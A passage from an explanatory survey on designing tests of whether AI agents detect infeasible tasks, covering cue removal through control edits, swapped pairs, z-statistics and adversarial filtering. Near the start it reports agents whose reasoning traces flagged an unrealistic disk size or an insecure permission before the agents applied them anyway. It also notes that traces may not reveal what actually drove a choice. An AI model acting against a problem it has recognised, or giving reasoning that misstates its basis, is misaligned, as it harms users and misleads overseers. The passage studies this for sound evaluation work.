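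An agent that continues may still have noticed the obstacle. It may be answering from memory, as Cheng and colleagues suspect some models did, or putting the user's request first.

### What can a written reasoning trace establish?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and these traces show that a model can recognise a problem without acting on it. In one BLIND-ACT run, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk was unrealistic, then typed in the number because the user had asked for it. In another, o4-mini called a file permission insecure and recommended a safer one, but applied the insecure one.

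A trace is also hard to interpret when an agent stops correctly. The agent may write "Room 4B is not on the list" without having opened the list, which we can check in the log. But even if it did open the list, we can't tell from that sentence whether it had already decided to stop when it read the request.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) studied what models write when given only the answer options. GPT-5 got 55.7% right this way on ARC, a school science test. In 180 sampled traces from three other models, the models sometimes used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. Among the traces with a guessed question, it matched the original in 83% of those with correct answers and 9% of those with wrong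 answers.

Balepur and colleagues first checked whether the traces were informative. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, GPT-5 could predict the chosen answer from the trace over 90% of the time, and the traces mentioned planted cues, such as duplicate options. The researchers treat the traces as "soft evidence", which seems right, because the checks show that a trace agrees with the answer but not that the trace produced it. If a model gives the same answer without reasoning, the trace may justify a choice the model would have made anyway. A model that mentions a duplicate option also might not mention a subtler cue, such as the length of a request.

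A trace can still help a tester decide what to test. In one question about a reaction that gives off heat, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, noting in its trace that the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct but belongs in a kitchen, the model switched to the glass bottle. Likewise, if an agent says it stopped because "Quorvex-9" doesn't sound like a room, a tester can add Quorvex-9 to the room list and run the task again.

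## How can surface cues be removed, and which ones remain?

Adding Quorvex-9 to the room list turns an infeasible task into a feasible one with the same odd name. A test builder can do this throughout a test set so that odd names are as common in feasible tasks as in infeasible ones. Most other remedies for surface cues also leave the cue in place but stop it from predicting the label.

### Control edits and repairs

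Suppose a builder makes 100 tasks infeasible by removing a tool that each task needs, so a short tool list marks the infeasible tasks. The builder can then make 100 controls by removing an unneeded tool from copies of the same original tasks. These controls also have short tool lists, but they stay feasible.

Leaving the originals in the test set would partly undo this. With 100 originals, 100 controls and 100 variants, an agent that stops at every short list would catch all the infeasible tasks and wrongly stop on only half of the feasible ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 75%, compared with 50% if the tester used only the variants and controls.

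Controls for missing tools take little extra work because Cheng and colleagues already collect the successful runs on each task. The builder can safely remove any tool that one of these runs did not use, because an agent could repeat that run without it. In the refund example, one model found the order by its number and never read the refund policy. The control could therefore omit the policy tool and the search by customer name, while the variant omits "refund" and "send email".

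A classifier might still learn which tools tend to be missing from infeasible tasks, because "refund" would be missing mostly from variants and the policy tool mostly from controls. To prevent this, the builder can also remove "refund" from tasks that don't need it, such as a question about a delivery date.

Builders can also edit impossible tasks to make them feasible. A company's records may contain requests that staff turned down because a contact was missing, and a builder could add the contact. An edited task is then not always infeasible. But such requests take time to collect, and adding a record leaves a different trace from deleting one. A deleted customer leaves a gap in the numbering, while a new one may appear at the end of the list. If every deletion makes a task infeasible and every addition makes one feasible, a classifier can use these traces to tell which tasks are feasible.

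### Swapping instead of deleting

A swap avoids the difference between adding and deleting. Suppose two room lists are identical except that one contains 4B where the other contains 4D. The builder combines each list with two requests:

| Request | List with 4B | List with 4D |
|---|---|---|
| Move the meeting to room 4B | Feasible | Infeasible |
| Move the meeting to room 4D | Infeasible | Feasible |

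Each request appears in one feasible task and one infeasible task, and so does each list. A baseline that sees only the requests or only the lists therefore gets exactly half of the tasks right. The lists are also the same length, so neither has a gap.

This design keeps the instruction identical while the environment changes, as Variant B does. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes a precedent in VQA 2.0, a collection of questions about pictures. Its builders took each question and picture from an earlier collection and added a second picture with a different answer to the same question.

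The swap also takes the name of the missing room from a feasible task, so the name can't sound invented. This requires at least two environments with different room lists, because a room on a shared list would exist in every task. The request shouldn't name the environment. If it asked for "room 4B in the Leeds office", a classifier trained on enough tasks could learn which rooms Leeds has. The builder also has to change every reference to the room. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns that replacing keywords from an incomplete list can create new correlations, which might happen here if a calendar note still called 4B "the projector room".

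The table follows the pattern of the logical function XOR, in which the answer depends on both inputs and can't be predicted from either one alone. Schwartz and Stanovsky use XOR to show that balancing can go too far. If each combination of request and list were feasible half the time, nothing the agent could see would predict feasibility, and the test would measure nothing. A builder should therefore balance feasibility for each request and each list separately, but not for each combination of the two.

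### Two formulas that differ in one place

A very clean example of a minimal edit comes from logic. A *satisfiability problem* asks whether some choice of true and false values can meet a set of conditions. Consider these conditions for a party:

1. Ann comes or Ben comes.
2. Ann comes or Ben stays away.
3. Ann stays away or Cal comes.
4. Ann stays away or Cal stays away.

The first two conditions can both hold only if Ann comes. Cal must then come because of condition 3 and stay away because of condition 4, so no guest list works. But if condition 4 becomes "Ann comes or Cal stays away", Ann and Cal can both come.

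In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) generated millions of such problems to train a neural network called NeuroSAT. Their program adds random conditions until a conventional solver finds that no solution exists. The program then reverses one part of the last condition, such as "Ann stays away", which always makes the problem solvable again. The earlier conditions had a solution, and every part of the last condition must have been false under it. Reversing one part makes it true, so the old solution now satisfies every condition.

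The two problems in a pair have the same number of conditions, the same lengths and the same variables. Reversing a part doesn't favour negative words either, because the program negates each part at random and the reversal adds a negation as often as it removes one. Reversing the part again restores the first problem, so the edit leaves no trace of which problem came first. Swapping 4B and 4D can also be undone by repeating it, but deleting 4B cannot.

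Selsam and colleagues built the pairs this way because "crude statistics" can perfectly predict the answer in some collections of satisfiability problems. In their collection, a problem with 40 variables has almost 200 conditions, and the members of a pair differ in one part out of about a thousand. An LSTM, a general-purpose neural network, couldn't beat 50% accuracy even on the problems it had trained on.

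NeuroSAT, whose structure suits these problems, classified 85% of them correctly, including 96% of the unsolvable problems and 73% of the solvable ones. Selsam and colleagues extracted a working solution from the network's internal values for 70% of the solvable problems. This is much better evidence than accuracy alone that the network was searching for solutions and not relying on a cue.

### Testing whether a word still predicts the label

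Agent tasks contain ordinary language, so a builder can't rule out cues by construction as easily. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a standard for checking the result. They define a *competency problem* as one in which no single feature, such as a word, gives any information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means

P(infeasible | word) = 0.5 for every word

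They argue that language understanding should meet this standard. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews than unfavourable ones, but a competent reader knows that the word can be sarcastic and considers the whole sentence. The assumption suits the meeting-room tasks well, because no word in the request determines whether a room is on the list.

Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who starts with unbiased examples and throws some away. Suppose a writer discards a feasible task containing "archived" with probability *r*. The share of the remaining "archived" tasks that are infeasible is then

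1 / (2 − *r*)

If *r* is 2/3, the share is 75%. Collecting more tasks from the same writer doesn't change this share. Adding writers helps if their habits differ, but not if the same instructions influence them all. Gardner and colleagues suggest prompting writers with pictures instead of text, or giving them random words to include.

#### The z-statistic

To test whether a word deviates from the expected share, Gardner and colleagues compute

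z = (*p* − *p*₀) / √[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*]

Here *n* is the number of items containing the word, *p* is the share of them that are infeasible, and *p*₀ is the share expected without a cue. Suppose a word occurs in 40 items, 30 of them infeasible, and half of the whole set is infeasible. Then

z = (0.75 − 0.5) / √(0.25/40) = 0.25/0.079 ≈ 3.2

An unrelated word would lean this far towards infeasibility only about once in 900 times. But if the tester checks 500 such words that each occur 40 times, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one will do so by luck. To keep that chance near 1%, the tester would need a threshold of about 4.1, which this word doesn't reach. The formula also assumes that the items are independent, so the evidence would be much weaker if most of the 30 came from one sentence template.

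The z-statistic handles rare words better than PMI. "Marzipan", which occurred only once, has a z of 1, compared with 5.1 for "archived". A slight imbalance in a common word can also count as strong evidence. If 1,100 of 2,000 requests containing "for" are infeasible, the PMI is only 0.14, but z is 4.5.

In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z-statistics for neutral sentences. Such slight imbalances can affect a model. When Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI, the probability it assigned to a class was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with the highest z-statistics for that class than for words with the lowest. However, one-word inputs are unnatural, and the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

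#### When edits remove a cue

Gardner and colleagues also worked out when small edits remove such a cue. The result depends on *s*, the share of edited items containing the word whose label changed. If a share *q* of the original items with the word were infeasible and the edits leave the word in place, the new share is

*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*s*

If half of the edits change the label, the share of infeasible tasks among edited items containing a given word is 50%, whatever the original share *q* was. If all of the edits change the label, a share of 75% becomes 25%, so the word now predicts feasibility. Pooling the edited items with their originals cancels this out, but only for words that the edits leave alone. A word that the edits insert appears only in edited items, so if every edit makes its task infeasible, that word predicts infeasibility perfectly. Making half of the edits control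 edits, which keep the label, solves this problem too, provided that both kinds of edit insert the same words.

The result relies on strong assumptions, especially that label changes don't depend on which words the editor changes. Gardner and colleagues treat it as a guideline, and their evidence comes from two datasets. In edited yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, a typical word's *s* was 0.43, and almost all words fell within the range expected by chance. In edited film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the imbalances looked much the same as before. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the share of edits that changed the label may not fully explain the different results.

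### Cues in edited data

Researchers have edited training data as well as tests to remove cues. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to edit film reviews and SNLI pairs as little as possible while changing the correct label. Some workers changed the SNLI premise and kept the hypothesis, so the same hypothesis appeared with different labels. A network given only the hypotheses had labelled 69% of the original pairs correctly, but it did little better than guessing after training on the original and edited pairs together.

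Each edit cost $0.65 and each check cost $0.15. Three people checked each SNLI pair, and Kaushik and colleagues still discarded about 9% of the SNLI data.

The edited film reviews seem to have had regularities of their own. A network trained on original reviews classified 79.3% of other originals correctly, while one trained on edited reviews classified 89.1% of other edited reviews correctly. The editors may have expressed opinions more bluntly than the original reviewers. Both networks did much worse on the other kind of review. The first classified 55.7% of edited reviews correctly, and the second classified 62.5% of originals correctly.

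Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that the SNLI edits had strengthened two known cues, negation and the number of words a hypothesis shares with its premise. The workers also added text more often than they removed it. In 1,462 pairs they only inserted words, and in 562 they only deleted them. In a similar set of edited BoolQ questions, the counts were 536 and 44. If workers edited feasible agent tasks to make them infeasible, the same habit would make the infeasible versions longer.

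Editors who always change the same thing can also teach a model to ignore everything else. If they turn "eating" into "drinking" but never "two children" into "three children", the model may learn to ignore the number of children. Joshi and He trained a model on insertions alone, and it got 55.0% right on pairs that differed by a negation, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) also found that counterfactual edits could make models less robust, in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. Similarly, an agent whose infeasible training tasks all lack a tool might learn to check its tool list and overlook a missing file.

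Language models can leave more obvious traces. *iFlip* (2026) has a model rewrite a text repeatedly until a classifier changes its label. In one failed case, the model had to make "A man making designs in the dirt outside" contradict the premise. By the fourth round, the text had grown from 8 words to 46 and included the phrase "in total contradiction to the original scene". This is a single example, but a builder who rewrites requests until a judge calls them infeasible could end up with requests that explicitly mention the obstacle.

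One precaution is to keep edited items out of training. Srikanth and Rudinger did this with their rewritten contexts, so the models could not learn any new cues that the rewriting introduced. Gardner and colleagues suggest using different editing methods for training and test data, which would help developers who also want to train on edited tasks.

### Balancing within each template

Besides edits, cues can also come from infeasible tasks clustering in one program or sentence template. Giving every program and template the same share of infeasible tasks, not necessarily 50%, removes these cues. Pairs do this automatically, because each feasible task has an infeasible partner in the same program with the same template.

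Repairing an existing set is harder. In the 198 OSWorld tasks discussed earlier, 10 of the 26 GIMP tasks are infeasible, compared with 11 of the other 172, or 6.4%. To bring GIMP's infeasible rate down to about 6.4%, the builders could add about 130 feasible GIMP tasks or drop nine of the ten infeasible ones. Dropping tasks takes little work but would leave only 12 infeasible tasks in the whole set.

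### Adversarial filtering

The remedies so far work best when the builder already suspects a particular cue. *Adversarial filtering* uses a model to find items that are easy to predict, whatever the reason, and removes them. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a widely used version called AFLite, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more thoroughly. It has four steps:

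1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, discard that part, and use the model to convert each remaining item into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining items at random many times. For each split, train a simple classifier on one part and let it label the other.
3. Calculate each item's *predictability*, the share of these labels that were correct.
4. Remove the most predictable items above a threshold, then repeat from step 2 until few such items remain.

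Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with features from three models of increasing strength. The table shows accuracy after training and testing on the full or filtered data. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Tested on SNLI | No filter | ESIM filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
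| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

Filtering greatly reduced what the hypotheses revealed but did not eliminate it. The RoBERTa filter left only 92,000 of 550,000 training examples. If a filter removed the same proportion of the 1,036 infeasible tasks that Cheng and colleagues built, about 170 would remain.

People also did worse on the filtered data, probably because the filter removed some items that were just easy. The filter used both the premise and the hypothesis, so it couldn't distinguish an obvious relation between them from a surface cue. For infeasible tasks, it would be better to give the filter only the requests or only the tool lists, because items it can predict from one part alone are more likely to contain leaks. The builder would also have to remove both members of a pair to keep the classes balanced.

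#### Tuning a test against one model

A filtered set may be unfairly hard for the model used to filter it. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four test sets with each of 18 models and ranked all 18 on the results. Nearly every model fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. If a builder filtered agent tasks with one company's model, that company's agents might look worse than they are.

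The rankings also depended on the choice of filter in other cases. On MultiNLI, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The scores were then all close together and near chance, so a few items could change the order of the models. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several models in the filter might reduce both problems.

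Stronger filters also kept more of the items whose labels people disagreed about, and combining models wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks labelled infeasible are really feasible. If a filter removes 80% of the correctly labelled tasks but none of the mislabelled ones, 240 remain, and 21% of them are mislabelled. This is an extreme case, and AFLite did remove most of the deliberately mislabelled points in an artificial dataset that Le Bras and colleagues built. Still, a builder should recheck the labels after filtering.

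Filtering also removes only the patterns that the filtering model can detect. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the result as an arms race. On HellaSwag, which an earlier kind of adversarial filter helped create, the best score rose from 47% to 93% within a year or two. Part of that rise may reflect real ability, but a stronger model can find weaker cues. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues that benchmark builders should directly fix the problems that motivate adversarial filtering, for example by checking labels and using enough test items.

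### Cues that belong to the problem

Some cues don't come from writers or edits. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) generated logic puzzles from facts and rules, such as "Alice is kind" and "If kind, then happy". The task is to decide whether a statement, such as "Alice is happy", follows from them.

Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so puzzles with more rules tend to have more provable statements. In the main collection, the statement was provable in 92.7% of the puzzles with 80 rules. The number of rules is therefore an unintended cue.

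BERT used the number of rules as a cue. On the puzzles that required the most steps, the accuracy of a model trained on the main collection fell from 95.5% to 88.3% after Zhang and colleagues balanced the number of rules. Training on the balanced puzzles raised accuracy from 57.3% to 68.1% on hard puzzles from a different generator. BERT had the capacity to reason properly, since Zhang and colleagues showed that it could solve the puzzles if they set its weights by hand.

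Balancing labels by discarding puzzles requires a larger starting set. Suppose the rarer label makes up a share *m* of the puzzles with some feature, and the final set must keep its original size and the feature must stay equally common. Equalising the labels then requires starting with about 0.5/*m* times as many puzzles. The table shows the result for one combination of features.

| Puzzles with | Provable | Puzzles needed |
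|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts, about 2.7 conditions per rule | 97.5% | 20 times as many |
| 15 facts, about 2.7 conditions per rule, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times as many |

Each fact counts as a rule with one condition when calculating the average number of conditions. Other combinations may be even more uneven, and there are many features that nobody has thought to check. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all of them together is computationally infeasible.

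NeuroSAT's pairs avoid part of this limit. Satisfiability problems have a similar inherent cue, because adding a condition can only make a solution less likely. But both problems in a pair have the same number of conditions, so the count doesn't predict the answer. Pairing balances every feature the two problems share, including those the builder never considered. It can't balance the features that differ between them, so how the builder makes the edit still matters.

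Agent tasks have inherent cues too. Adding a tool may distract an agent, but it doesn't normally make a feasible task impossible, so longer tool lists should correlate with feasibility. Longer requests should correlate with infeasibility, because they contain more requirements that can fail. If each requirement has an independent 95% chance of being possible, 5% of requests with one requirement are infeasible, compared with 40% of those with ten. Balancing the one-requirement requests by discarding feasible ones would leave only a tenth of them, a loss that using pairs would avoid.

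An office assistant has good reason to use such cues, for example by checking a ten-part request more carefully. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that training data should keep useful default assumptions, since people rarely state the whole context. A test of whether an agent checks its environment has a narrower purpose, so its builder can balance these cues without implying that agents should always ignore them.

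Other cues remain because the builder can't easily change the environment. A room list is easy to edit, but most builders can't make a second version of GIMP that has the missing feature. They have to change the request instead, and its wording may reveal whether the task is feasible. Cues that depend on background knowledge are also hard to remove. A feasible version of the YouTube request could keep the same wording only in a simulated world where the site was already running 46 years ago.
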